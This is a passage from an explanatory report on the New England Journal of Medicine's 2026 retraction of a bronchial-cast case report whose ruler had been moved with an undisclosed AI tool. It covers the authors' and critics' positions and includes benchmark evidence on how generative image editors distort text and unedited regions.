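# The New England Journal of Medicine's 2026 retraction of an AI-altered patient photograph

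## The photograph, the complaint and the retraction

On 29 April 2026 the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) retracted a short report it had published 11 days earlier. The report, by two Beijing doctors, described an 87-year-old man who had breathed forest-fire smoke for hours and whose airways had filled with black, branching plugs called bronchial casts. It centred on a photograph of the removed casts with a measuring tape above them. The doctors had used an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to move the tape there and had not told the journal. A reader noticed that the numbers on the tape in the published photograph did not form a correct sequence.

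The Massachusetts Medical Society publishes NEJM, a weekly medical journal founded in 1812. Few journals influence doctors more. Its 2024 impact factor, roughly the number of citations an average article from the previous two years received that year, was 78.5, the second highest among 168 general medicine journals.

The report ran in the New England Journal of Medicine's Images in Clinical Medicine section, which publishes a striking clinical picture with a short account of the case. The journal's guide to its features lists the section among its teaching tools, under the heading "Identify Signs and Conditions". An entry tests no treatment and has no data to analyse, so nearly all of its value depends on the picture being genuine. Casts had appeared in the journal before. Improbable Research's *Breathing* (2018) shared a picture that two San Francisco doctors, Gavitt Woodard and Georg Wieselthaler,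 had published there that November. It showed a cast of the right bronchial tree that a 36-year-old man with heart failure had coughed up.

In the New England Journal of Medicine's *Call for Submissions*, the editors asked for pictures showing how climate change affects health, to run in the section in April 2026 for "Earth Month". It was the second year they had done so, and the first collection had included extreme heat and the changing range of disease-carrying animals. They wanted "striking, high-quality clinical images", each with a concise legend and an explanation linking the case to the climate, and they took submissions until 5 January 2026. The first subject they suggested was lung injury from wildfires, as seen in chest imaging. The Beijing report's photograph of casts pulled from a smoke victim's airways suited the request well, and the report ran in the April series.

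### The patient

Yuling Wang of Daxing Teaching Hospital and Xiangdong Mu of Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital described the case briefly, as the section requires, in *Bronchial Casts from Inhalation of Forest-Fire Smoke* (2026). The most detailed retelling is Galvin's *Cast Off*, a physician's column in the *Rockaway Times*, a local New York paper.

The man came to the emergency department struggling to breathe after several hours in thick smoke. He was taking 29 breaths a minute (Galvin gives 12 to 14 as normal), and his blood oxygen saturation was 85 per cent (normal is 95 to 98). The doctors heard crackles across his lungs through a stethoscope, and a chest X-ray showed a diffuse haze, which they later attributed to pneumonia, which he also had. He had no skin burns and no sign of heat damage in his upper airway. His carbon dioxide level was normal, which suggests he was still moving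 enough air in and out at this point.

Then he got worse, and the doctors passed a breathing tube into his windpipe and connected him to a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs. Getting air in was harder than the doctors expected, and the pressure in his airways ran high. A blocked airway produces this pattern. *An atypical airway cast* (Ng and Wong, 2023) gives figures from a similar case in Hong Kong, in which a 60-year-old man needed little help from the ventilator at first. On the third day after the fire, the peak pressure reached 50 centimetres of water while each breath delivered only 200 millilitres. After surgeons cleared the obstruction, a breath delivered 550 millilitres.

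The Beijing doctors looked for the obstruction with a bronchoscope, a thin flexible tube with a camera that goes down the windpipe. They found black casts lying over the carina, where the windpipe splits into the two main bronchi, and extending into the bronchi. A plug there can obstruct both lungs at once. The doctors removed the casts with a cryoprobe, a slender instrument with a very cold tip that freezes to the material so that both can be pulled out together.

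Three days later the man came off the breathing tube. The doctors treated his pneumonia, and he went home after a week in hospital. At a follow-up visit two weeks later his breathing was normal.

The doctors removed bronchial casts, not lung tissue. These are plugs of mucus, soot or other material that have taken the branching shape of the airways they filled. *Bronchial cast hiding a lung cancer*, a report of another patient, also calls the condition plastic bronchitis. Casts are usually white, tan or beige, according to Upworthy's *Struggling to breathe, 87-year-old rushed to ER after hours of wildfire smoke* (2026). Wang and Mu attributed this patient's casts to particles inhaled with the smoke, which would explain their black colour.

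*New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper*, Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, mistakenly referred to "bronchial tissues" taken from the man's lungs. An 87-year-old could hardly lose that much lung tissue and go home within a week, so a reader who takes the black branches for tissue has a reason unrelated to AI to doubt the photograph.

The distinction is less clear in some cases of smoke inhalation. The obstruction that Ng and Wong describe was largely slough, which is tissue from the airway lining that died and came away after the injury. Even so, the surgeons removed debris that was blocking the airway, not working lung.

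Other papers describe airway casts after smoke inhalation, so the clinical account from Beijing is plausible regardless of the photograph. *Nebulized heparin and N-acetylcysteine for smoke inhalational injury* (Ashraf, Bajantri and colleagues, 2018) describes casts of fibrin, the protein that holds blood clots together, as the main cause of airway damage in such patients. *Significant Airway Obstruction by Carbonaceous Fibrin Casts in a Child* (Wolfe, Stillwell and Veress, 2024) reports sooty casts of this kind in a young smoke victim.

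### Eleven days in April

NEJM published the report on Saturday 18 April, and the press covered it within days. Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man's Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026) presented the case as an example of the less obvious harms of a hotter, drier climate. The *New York Post* had the story by 21 April, and MedPage Today, a news site for doctors, also reported it. On 27 April, Upworthy compared the case to science-fiction films. Neither Gizmodo nor Upworthy remarked on the ruler.

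Shortly after publication, a commenter questioned the photograph on PubPeer, a website where readers, often anonymous, discuss published papers. *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, reproduces the comment. The commenter called the measuring tape the "biggest giveaway" because its scale started at 30 or 40, presumably centimetres, which seemed highly unusual for a scientific image. The numbers between 30 and 40 were also out of sequence. The commenter read them as 1, 3, ?, 4, ?, ?, ?, ?, 9, with question marks apparently standing for illegible figures.

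The odd starting point is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who lays the middle of a tape measure beside a specimen can get a scale that begins at 30. The sequence of numbers is stronger evidence, because no manufacturer prints a tape that way. Many tapes show only the last digit between multiples of ten, so the nine marks after 30 should read 1 to 9 in order. If each item in the commenter's list is one mark, the 1, 4 and 9 are in the right places, a 3 is where the 2 should be, and the other five are illegible.

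Mu replied on the same page that the pair had made a "minor image adjustment" to straighten the ruler, and apologised for not disclosing it. The parts of the reply that Retraction Watch reproduces do not mention AI.

The AI tool does appear in the notice of 29 April, which was a retraction. A retraction is a published notice that withdraws an article from the scientific record. The article stays visible but is marked so that later readers can see it no longer counts. A correction is a milder published notice that repairs an error while the article stands. Corrections can be large. Retraction Watch, in *NEJM paper retracted for "inaccuracies in the analytic database and data analyses"*, describes a 500-word correction in NEJM that changed the text and tables of a much-cited study of a drug for heart-surgery patients, though not its outcomes.

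In the notice, Wang and Mu write that they "were unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation" and had used an AI tool "to move the ruler to the top of the image". They conclude, "We therefore wish to retract our image and case report."

Formally, the authors withdrew the paper and the journal published their withdrawal. Manusights' *NEJM's AI Policy*, a commercial guide for people who submit papers, describes it that way, while most headlines said that NEJM retracted the paper. The headlines may be close to right, because the authors told Futurism that they had drafted their statement "following the journal's suggestions", so the editors were involved to some extent. It is unclear who first proposed a retraction and whether the editors would have gone ahead without the authors' agreement.

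The journal added an editor's note reminding authors that they must disclose "any use of AI tools and any changes made to images". In that sentence, the journal made no finding about the casts and did not accuse anyone of inventing them.

According to Retraction Watch, this was NEJM's first retraction since 2020, when NEJM and *The Lancet* both retracted papers on treating Covid-19 that relied on data from a private company, Surgisphere. Outside reviewers could not get access to the data behind the Surgisphere findings, whereas the only fault the authors name here is an undeclared change to the position of a ruler.

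News outlets began updating their coverage around 1 May. Gizmodo added an editor's note of that date to its April article, saying that neither the journal nor the authors had indicated any inaccuracy in the clinical findings. Retraction Watch added comments from Mu to its own report the same day. MedPage Today also added a note to its story, according to Tangermann, who presented the case as one of many examples of shoddy AI-generated work. *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research*, by Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, was calmer and drew a set of rules for authors from the case. Galvin and Upworthy both tell the original story without mentioning the retraction.

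### What is not public

The most important missing item is the raw image, the file the camera saved before any editing. Comparing it with the published photograph would show what had changed. Mu says NEJM has the original files. When Futurism asked for the picture, the authors declined to send it, saying the editorial office already had all the original material and could answer questions about it. The journal has not released the raw image.

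Wang and Mu also do not name the AI tool in the notice or in their replies to Retraction Watch and Futurism. The name matters because people now apply the word "AI" to quite different kinds of software. Some programs help a user select and move an object, while a generative image editor produces new pixels, usually from a written instruction, and may redraw more than the user asked for.

NEJM has not publicly described its checks on the image. The journal did not immediately respond to Retraction Watch, and Harleen Marwah, listed as the journal's editor for the image, had not replied when Retraction Watch published its story. Outsiders do not know whether anyone at NEJM looked closely at the ruler before 18 April, whether the PubPeer comment or something else alerted the editors, or whether anyone has since compared the raw image with the published one.

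No reissued report, hospital inquiry or further statement from NEJM has come to light since May 2026. No Chinese-language coverage of the case has come to light either, though the Chinese press covered an unrelated medical paper in November 2026. Xiong and Feng (2026) reported in *Medical Experiment Images Suspected to Be AI-Generated* that the ruler shown in that paper had 12 divisions to the centimetre.

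## How the authors, the journal and the critics see it

The raw image is not public, so outsiders have had to judge the case from the published photograph, the notice and Wang and Mu's later statements. Wang and Mu maintain that they tidied a ruler and changed nothing else. Some readers believe them and would have let the report stand with the original photograph. Editors object that the edit was not disclosed, however small it was. The harshest critics no longer trust the picture, blame the journal for printing it, or both.

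### The authors' account

The authors have explained themselves in a PubPeer reply from Mu, an email from Mu to Retraction Watch, and a longer statement to Tangermann at Futurism. Each time they said broadly that the patient was critically ill and that the ruler went down crooked in the rush to save him. They said they later changed its angle and position to make the picture neater and the scale readable. Doctors treating a man who cannot breathe have more urgent work than straightening a ruler, and they cannot retake the same photograph the next day.

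The ruler's numbers are harder to explain, and the authors have said more about them than about anything else. Mu told Retraction Watch that the ruler's scale is accurate and that moving it caused "the slight disorder of the numbers". On PubPeer, Mu called the numbering "an unintended artifact". The authors also assured Tangermann that the ruler "was not AI-generated". This matters because an invented ruler would be false evidence of the casts' size. On their account, the tool moved a real ruler that lay beside the casts, which presented the same evidence more clearly.

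Wang and Mu also cite the wrong numbers on the ruler in their defence. "It would have been very easy to fix those disordered numbers with AI," Mu wrote, but the authors left them alone to keep the data "authentic and traceable". Someone trying to deceive the journal would presumably have corrected the errors, which anybody could see and which one more instruction to the AI might have fixed.

This argument holds only if the authors noticed the numbers before they submitted the picture and decided to leave them. They could have done so even if the artifact was unintended, as Mu has said, because the tool could have garbled the numbers first. They have not said publicly when they noticed.

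Mu wrote on PubPeer that the edit changed no clinical findings, anatomical structures or diagnostic information, and that the conclusions remain "fully valid and intact". The doctors' main observations were the blocked airway, the casts over the carina and the patient's recovery once the casts were out, and none of these depends on the ruler. Mu added that the original images and the patient's complete medical records had gone to the journal "for verification". If the authors had faked the casts, the editors could have used those files to prove it.

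Wang and Mu admit only one fault, that they did not disclose the edit. They told Tangermann that they lacked "a full understanding" of the journal's policies, which differs slightly from the statement in the notice that they were unaware of them. The notice, which they drafted from the journal's suggestions, includes the admission but leaves out the emergency, the crooked ruler and the argument about good faith that they offer in their defence. The editors' advice may be part of the reason for these omissions.

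### Readers who would have corrected the report

The first comment under the Retraction Watch story begins, "This feels like an honest mistake." The commenter wonders whether a corrigendum (a correction of an error by the authors) that included the original, unmodified image would have been "a more proportionate response." A single anonymous comment has no authority and doesn't show how many people agree, but the argument for a correction is reasonable and doesn't depend on this comment.

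The case for a correction instead of a retraction starts from the clinical findings, which the journal has not disputed. NEJM also lets authors use AI to prepare material for publication, as Gizmodo noted, provided they disclose it. On this view, Wang and Mu's offence was failing to declare their use of AI. The journal could have published the missing declaration and replaced the altered photograph with the original, in which the ruler was crooked. Readers would then have had a genuine picture, a usable scale and an honest account of what had happened, whereas the retraction leaves them with a picture they know to be altered and no replacement.

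The retraction also means doctors lose a useful teaching case. Its practical lesson is that an unexpected rise in airway pressure in a smoke victim on a ventilator is a reason to look for a cast, because removing it may reverse the patient's decline. Nobody has shown that lesson to be mistaken, but few would now teach from the report. The authors also have a retraction on their record, the same penalty the Surgisphere papers received.

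All of this holds only if the original matches the published photograph in everything except the ruler. The commenter appears to take that on trust. But if the journal had printed the original in a correction, other readers could have compared the two pictures themselves.

### The journal and editors who share its view

The journal requires authors to disclose changes to images, whatever software they used. The editor's note reminds authors of this duty and makes no exception for small or cosmetic changes. A doctor who had straightened the ruler by hand in an ordinary photo editor would also have had to disclose it. Mu replies that the adjustment was minor, but an editor could accept that and still find that the authors broke the rule.

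According to Tangermann, NEJM's policies require authors to disclose the use of "large language models, chatbots, or image creators" at submission. The timing matters because an editor who learns of an edit then can ask for the original, compare the two and choose which to print. Wang and Mu acknowledged their edit only after publication, when a stranger had complained in public.

Under the same policies, authors should review and edit whatever an AI tool produces, so that they do not submit output that is "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". This weakens the authors' best argument, which is Mu's claim that the uncorrected numbers are a sign of honesty, because the policy makes authors responsible for stopping such errors before they reach the journal. The policy did not call for a second undeclared edit to repair the ruler. Wang and Mu could have sent the original, or sent the edited version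 and said what they had done to it.

NEJM has not explained its reasoning beyond the editor's note. The fullest statement of the editors' view comes from a LinkedIn post by Monnerat, the deputy editor at *The Lancet*, who was not speaking for NEJM. Monnerat wrote that using AI in a manuscript is "not automatically a problem", but that undisclosed or poorly documented use is.

Monnerat advises authors to read the journal's policy before they submit, because the rules differ between journals, and to disclose any help AI gave with writing, editing, translation, figures, code or analysis. If AI contributed to the research itself, for instance by measuring something or interpreting an image, Monnerat says a general disclosure is not enough and authors should describe its part in the methods section.

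Monnerat's advice on pictures applies directly to the Beijing case. Authors should treat scientific images "as evidence, not illustrations", because moving an object such as a ruler, a lesion, a cell or a label "can change interpretation". A ruler in a photograph of a specimen shows the specimen's size reliably only if it lay about as far from the camera as the specimen did and nobody has resized it since. If someone moves or stretches it afterwards, a reader may measure the wrong length and have no way of knowing. Wang and Mu, however, treat the ruler as separate from the picture's clinical content when they say that they changed no clinical information.

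The two sides also mean different things by "traceable". Monnerat wants authors to preserve an image's provenance by keeping the raw files, the prompts they gave the tool, the edited versions and a record of every change. Mu uses the word for the decision to leave the wrong numbers in the picture. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) is closer to Monnerat, defining authenticity as "a documented relationship between an image and the world". Its example is the 1968 "Earthrise" photograph, which people trust because they know about the astronauts, the camera and the Apollo 8 mission behind it. The wrong numbers on the Beijing ruler gave readers a reason to be suspicious but no way to trace the original. The files Mu sent to NEJM might allow at least the editors to do that.

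A rule that covers any change to an image raises a problem for smartphone photographs, as some anonymous commenters at Retraction Watch noticed. One wrote that most smartphone camera apps already use AI to correct colour and sharpen focus. This commenter considered that a "fundamentally different issue" from moving a ruler, but still wanted authors to disclose clearly whether they had used AI. Another warned that some phones alter a picture before saving it, so a photographer may submit a processed image without knowing it. Monnerat leaves the limits open and ends the post by asking which uses of AI journals should allow, which they should allow only with disclosure and which they should forbid.

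### Critics who distrust the picture or the journal

Tangermann asks what other manipulations, "both intentional or unintentional", are getting through if merely moving a ruler can do this much damage. The possibility of unintentional damage weakens Wang and Mu's assurances without implying that they lied. They may have asked the tool only to move the ruler, but it evidently scrambled the numbers without being asked, and it could have redrawn part of the casts in the same step. A reader can quickly spot numbers that are out of order, but a black branch has no correct order, so even its owner might miss a change.

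A commenter at Retraction Watch reaches a similar conclusion more directly, asking how anyone can trust the rest of the image if the authors could use AI to change the scale. This is more of a complaint about the authors. People who alter one part of a picture without saying so lose some of the trust that readers would normally give them on the other parts.

Other critics think the casts look wrong. According to Tangermann, social media users objected that the photograph showed too many segments of the man's lungs. Another Retraction Watch commenter found the casts "a little too robust" and too even in colour, and doubted that doctors could easily pull such intact branches out of a living patient. The commenter had not been able to read the paywalled article and did not know whether the casts came from a living man or an autopsy. The commenter also mocked Mu's phrase about a slight disorder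 of the numbers, imagining a speeding driver offering it to a judge as an excuse.

These impressions come from anonymous people, and the commenters at Retraction Watch state no relevant expertise. Research-integrity specialists would be better judges, since some of them examine suspect figures for a living. None seems to have commented publicly on this photograph under their own name, and neither Retraction Watch nor Tangermann quotes one.

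The criticism of the journal does not depend on whether the casts are genuine. One commenter was "very surprised" that the most respected medical journal could miss the manipulation. The person who reported the problem on PubPeer found it by reading the numbers on a tape measure in the photograph. The photograph ran in a section built around single pictures, so it seems fair to expect an editor to have looked at all of it.

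Tangermann worries more broadly about the volume of AI-made work reaching journals, where papers that cite non-existent journals and studies have become common. Live Science's *AI images are more convincing than ever* groups the Beijing report with two papers retracted in 2024 over AI-generated figures that showed biologically impossible structures, and calls the known cases "likely just the tip of the iceberg". Unnoticed edits can't be counted, so this is a guess, but Mu's own defence gives it some support. If a correct ruler really was so easy to make, a less scrupulous author could make one, and the PubPeer commenter would have had much less to go on.

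To show that editors are worried too, Tangermann quotes *Resisting AI slop*, an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*. "Slop" is the usual insult for careless AI-made material. Thorp published the editorial in January 2026, about three months before the Beijing report appeared, so it is not a comment on the case. In the quoted passage, he argues that it "has never been more important" to publish papers that several people have judged, and to correct or retract them when those people make mistakes.

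The editorial is less gloomy than that use of it suggests. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, a summary for the association that publishes *Science*, describes how Thorp's journals use AI. One project checked 2,680 *Science* papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 69 per cent had shared their underlying data, as the journal requires. But people have to assess what such tools report, and Thorp concludes that using them takes "more human effort, not less". He thinks a small family of journals is less susceptible to slop because it can spend more effort on each paper, but he concedes that "no system, human or artificial, can catch everything." NEJM could cite that concession in its defence, though a critic could cite his point about human effort against it.

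### The four questions in dispute

People can combine these views. A reader may believe everything Mu has written and still support the retraction, because the authors kept quiet about the edit. Another may think that the journal was careless in April and then too harsh on the authors. The disagreement comes down to four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

1. What did the AI tool change? The authors say that it changed the ruler's angle and position and disordered the numbers along the way. Critics suspect that it altered the casts too.
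2. Would a correction have been enough? Those who think so are relying on the authors' answer to the question above, since the original photograph could repair the report only if it shows the same casts.
3. Could the journal have caught the edit before publication? Critics point to numbers that a reader found by eye, while NEJM has not described what checks it made.
4. What rule should govern such edits? NEJM requires disclosure, but a declared edit can still damage a picture, and Monnerat leaves open whether journals should forbid some uses of AI altogether.

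## What the AI tool may have changed in the photograph

Wang and Mu maintain that only the ruler's angle and position changed. That can't be quite right, because moving a ruler doesn't change the order of its numbers. The tool must have redrawn at least part of the ruler in the published photograph. Whether it also redrew the casts depends largely on what kind of tool it was, and Wang and Mu have not named it.

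### Descriptions of the edit

In the retraction notice, the authors wrote that they had moved the ruler to the top of the image. Mu told Retraction Watch that they "only slightly adjusted the angle and position", and wrote on PubPeer that they had straightened a tilted scale. In its own summary, Retraction Watch wrote that they had used AI to "superimpose" the tape.

Straightening a ruler where it lies turns it by a few degrees and alters a narrow strip of the picture. Moving it to the top is a bigger alteration because it leaves a gap. The photograph doesn't show what was under the ruler, so the gap has to be filled with invented detail. This would hardly matter if the ruler had been lying on an empty surface, but if it touched or crossed one of the casts, the software would have had to generate part of the cast. The authors do not mention in their public statements how far the ruler was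 moved or what was next to it.

"Superimpose" is probably a loose paraphrase. Retraction Watch does not attribute the word to the authors, who insist that a real ruler was there when they took the picture. Taken literally, it could mean that the ruler came from somewhere else, which would be as serious as inventing one.

Mu also described the picture imprecisely on PubPeer, calling it a "bronchoscopic image", which should mean a view from the camera inside the airway. The published photograph shows casts outside the body with a tape measure above them. Mu may have meant a picture taken during the bronchoscopy, but the phrase leaves some doubt about which "original images" the journal received.

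### Why a moved ruler keeps its numbers

Suppose someone cuts the ruler out of a photograph in an ordinary photo editor and puts it down elsewhere in the same picture. Each point p of the cut-out goes to a new point p′ given by

p′ = sRp + t

where s is the enlargement, R is a rotation and t is a shift. The same s, R and t apply to every point of the ruler.

Now take the centimetre marks. If one mark is at a, and d is the step from each mark to the next, then the mark k steps along is at a + kd. After the move it is at

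(sRa + t) + k(sRd)

The marks are still evenly spaced along a straight line, in their original order. Only the length and direction of the step from one mark to the next have changed. Each numeral moves with its mark, so the second mark after 30 still has a 2 beside it, though the 2 may be larger, smaller or tilted.

A move of this kind can blur small print, because the software averages neighbouring pixels when it rotates or resizes something. That might explain the numerals the PubPeer commenter found illegible, but it doesn't explain a 3 in the place of a 2 very well. One reader might misread a blurred 2, but Mu agrees that the adjustment put the numbers out of order. Correcting for a tilted camera also leaves the marks in order. To disorder them by cutting and pasting alone, someone would have had to cut up the image of the tape and rearrange the pieces, which nobody has suggested.

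So the tool generated new pixels for at least some of the ruler. The authors told Tangermann that the ruler "was not AI-generated". That may be true of the ruler lying beside the casts, but it is not entirely true of the one in the published picture. Mu's assurance that the scale is accurate would hold if the ruler had only been moved. But software that redrew the numerals may also have redrawn the marks between them, and it may not have spaced them correctly.

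The spacing of the ruler's marks matters because the ruler is the only measurement in the picture. If the tool enlarged the ruler 1.2 times and left the casts alone, a cast that is really 10 cm long would measure about 8.3 cm (10 ÷ 1.2) against it. If the tool shrank the ruler to 0.8 of its size, the same cast would measure 12.5 cm. Turning the ruler without resizing it would not affect the measurement. A redrawn ruler could also be wrong by different amounts along its length, and then no single correction would fix it.

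The diagnosis does not depend on the specimen's length, but readers compare the lengths of such specimens. Fox News' *patient coughs up blood clot in shape of lung passage* gives the length of the cast that NEJM pictured in 2018 as nearly 6 inches, or about 15 cm. If the ruler beside that cast had been enlarged 1.2 times, the cast would have appeared to be about 12.5 cm long.

### How a generative editor redraws a picture

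Most generative image editors move an object by generating a new picture rather than shifting the original pixels. They compress the photograph, produce a new compressed picture according to the user's instruction, and expand the result into pixels.

Compression comes first because processing every value in a full-size picture would take a lot of computation. *oboro* (2025), a paper on an image generator, describes a typical case. The encoder turns a picture 512 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, into a grid 64 positions square, with four numbers per position. This reduces 786,432 values to 16,384, a ratio of 48 to 1. Each position in the grid stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

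The editing happens in this compressed grid. SDEdit, a widely used method, adds random noise to the compressed photograph until part of the detail is gone, then removes the noise in steps, guided by the instruction. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) compares it with InstructPix2Pix, which was trained on pairs of before-and-after pictures and is guided by both the original picture and the instruction. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, but they too commonly work from a compressed code.

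Finally, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The finished picture has a ruler at the top because the instruction specified one. The software also redrew the casts, using the original as a guide, though they may look exactly as they did before. This process has no counterpart to the s, R and t of the cut-out, and it doesn't guarantee that the ruler keeps its length.

Small numerals lose detail when the picture is compressed. A numeral 24 pixels tall and 16 wide takes up 1,152 values in the original picture but only 24 in the compressed grid. According to *oboro*, the encoder may have already caused the illegible text that people often blame on the stage that removes the noise, and no later stage can recover the detail lost in encoding.

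Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, measured this damage separately from any editing. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text that a text-recognition program could read correctly. They passed each image through an encoder and straight back through its decoder, asked for no change at all, and ran the program again. These are the results for the smallest text, in images 1,024 pixels across:

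| What happened to the image | Small text still read correctly |
|---|---|
| Resizing only | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1 encoder and decoder | 83.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 encoder and decoder | 74.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL encoder and decoder | 31.4% |

All three scored above 96 per cent with large text, so the size of the numerals on the tape matters a great deal. Encoders that use a fixed vocabulary of codes, as many piece-by-piece generators do, did worse on small text, and the best of them preserved 35 per cent.

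Encoders have improved since. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much an encoder compresses a picture and how accurately the picture can be reconstructed. The model's developers trained their encoder on a large collection of text-rich images to reduce this trade-off. In examples from the companion *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), weaker encoders blur characters at moderate compression, merging their strokes and leaving faint ghosts between them. At higher compression, the words break up into noise. Newer commercial products still have problems with text. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users on what to try when small text is "hard to read".

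Blurring makes a numeral illegible, but it seldom turns a 2 into a clear 3. That error more likely came from the middle stage, where the software draws whatever looks right at each place. This works well enough for most surfaces, such as cloth or metal, where the exact details matter little. But a tape measure has only one correct numeral at each mark, and a generator that can draw a realistic tape measure may still put a 3 after a 1, because that sequence also looks plausible.

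### Tools that use a mask

Some editors confine the change to a masked area that the user or the software marks out. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ConserveEdit*, give the simplest reliable way of doing it, which is to let the generator redraw everything and then combine the two pictures pixel by pixel:

final = W × new + (1 − W) × old

W is 1 inside the mask, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. Wherever W is 0, the pixel is the same as in the original photograph. If the tool worked like this and the mask covered only the ruler, the published picture shows the casts as the camera recorded them. The generator could still have scrambled the ruler's numbers, because it would have redrawn everything inside the mask.

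A mask does not always give this protection. In *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explains that GPT-Image-1 treats the mask "as guidance only" and regenerates the whole image, reproducing the unmasked parts as closely as it can. The user quotes a warning about the mask in OpenAI's documentation, which said that the model "may not follow its exact shape with complete precision". A second thread, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, reproduces a reply in which OpenAI's support staff confirmed this as a known limitation and said that masks worked as expected in the older DALL·E 2. Someone who painted a mask over a ruler in GPT-Image-1 could reasonably have believed that the rest of the photograph would stay unchanged.

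The mask also has to be in the right place. Jiang and colleagues used masks drawn by software to test edits next to a face or text that was supposed to stay unchanged. Even when the original was pasted back outside the mask, the edit changed the face or text 48 per cent of the time. A mask drawn too widely around a ruler could include the tip of a cast beside it.

The disordered numbers therefore cannot show which kind of tool Wang and Mu used. The numbers could have come from a tool that redrew the whole photograph or from one that redrew only a masked strip and left every other pixel unchanged.

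### How much editors alter what they should leave alone

Researchers have measured how well AI image editors preserve the parts of a picture they weren't asked to change. Which results are relevant here depends on when the photograph was edited. NEJM's call for climate pictures closed on 5 January 2026, so if the Beijing report was a response to that call, the authors probably edited the photograph in 2025 or the first days of 2026.

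Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *PICABench*, tested image editors available around then. They put together 900 edits, mostly to real photographs, such as removing an object whose shadow should disappear too. They compared the area outside each edit with the original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB) on which higher is better. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is 10 per cent of the full range from black to white, and at 30 dB it is about 3 per cent.

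The table gives the range of averages over seven kinds of edit. It leaves out an eighth kind, which includes edits such as turning day into night, because those edits are meant to change the whole scene. The percentages are approximate conversions from decibels.

| Editor | Area outside the edit | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 15.0 to 17.6 dB | 13 to 18% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 19.9 to 23.7 dB | 7 to 10% |
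| GPT-Image-1.5 | 22.2 to 26.2 dB | 5 to 8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.3 to 27.5 dB | 4 to 7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 25.7 to 29.7 dB | 3 to 5% |

All five editors also changed the rest of the picture, and GPT-Image-1, the model in the forum threads, scored worst. But an editor would also score badly on this measure if it shifted the whole photograph sideways by two pixels or warmed its colours a little, even if it didn't alter any branch of a cast.

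Jiang and colleagues found larger changes when they tested Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 edits for which people had outlined the area to be changed. After one request, the area outside the outline scored 12.1 dB, which means a typical error of about a quarter of the full range of pixel values. Much of this error arose because the test used 512-pixel images, which are smaller than the editor handles best. On a sample of 160 edits at 1,024 pixels, the score was 22.3 dB, a smaller error.

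When Jiang and colleagues fed each result back into the editor, the damage grew, and in one example the editor gradually zoomed in on the scene. Zooming would be a particular problem in a picture with a ruler, because the casts and a redrawn ruler might not grow by the same amount. *Agent Banana* (2026), a paper on another editing system, describes a subtler effect of repeated editing. Areas the user thinks are untouched drift towards textures the generator tends to produce, while each version still looks realistic, "sometimes indistinguishable to the eye". Wang and Mu have not said how many attempts they made.

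*PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether an editor can move a ruler. The researchers gave 11 editors simple coloured shapes on plain or striped backgrounds, with instructions such as moving one shape 50 pixels to the right. Each task had one correct answer, so they could check every pixel. The score is the number of pixels the editor changed correctly, divided by the number it should have changed plus the number it changed wrongly, averaged over a range of colour tolerances. The best scores were 17.5 per cent for moving a shape, 13.2 per cent for rotating one and 7.8 per cent for resizing one, all from GPT-Image-2. Removing a shape was easier, at 50.6 per cent.

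These scores are harsh, because a shape a few pixels off target can lose most of the marks even if a person would call the result fine. The study's count of unwanted changes is more useful here. When the task required changing a large area, about 6 per cent of the picture or more, the typical editor visibly changed between one and eight times as much as it needed to. For the smallest areas, it changed between 50 and 1,400 times as much. A tape measure and the gap it leaves behind would probably count as a large area, and changing eight times that area could alter most of the photograph.

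Later results are somewhat better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausibility*, made 1,740 small edits to charts, slides, web pages and drawings, and scored 11 editors from 0 to 100 on how well they preserved everything else. GPT-Image-2 scored 84.5, in a range from 39 to 92. FLUX.1 Kontext scored highest but was also among the worst at carrying out the edit, and an editor that changes nothing would preserve a picture perfectly. OpenAI has since begun to promote precision, and its developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends one of its two newer models for work "where editing precision matters most".

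None of these tests involved a medical specimen. Posada and colleagues did use medical images, but of a very different kind: retinal scans, from a collection of 43,165 images of 6,157 eyes. They tested whether three editing methods could change the stage of an eye disease while keeping the eye recognisably the same. All three produced realistic scans. Four clinically trained readers then judged whether pairs of scans came from the same eye. When the team tuned SDEdit, one of the three methods, for realism and a successful edit, the readers judged the edited scan to be of a different eye more often than the same one. The other two methods did about as well as pairs of real scans.

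Editing the signs of a disease that affects the whole retina is much harder for the software than editing a ruler at the edge of a photograph, so that failure rate does not apply to the casts. The experiment is still relevant to Mu's assurance that no anatomical structures changed, because it shows that a medical picture can change in ways that matter and still look right. The authors' inspection of their own picture would be good evidence that no branch was missing or added, but weaker evidence that the surface texture and finest twigs were unchanged.

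If the tool redrew the whole frame, the benchmarks make it very likely that the pixels of the casts changed, but not that the casts changed shape. The researchers measured colours and positions, and nobody has counted how often an AI editing tool adds a branch to a branching object while moving something else.

### Whether the casts are believable

The critics' doubts are that the casts show too many segments, look too intact and are too evenly black.

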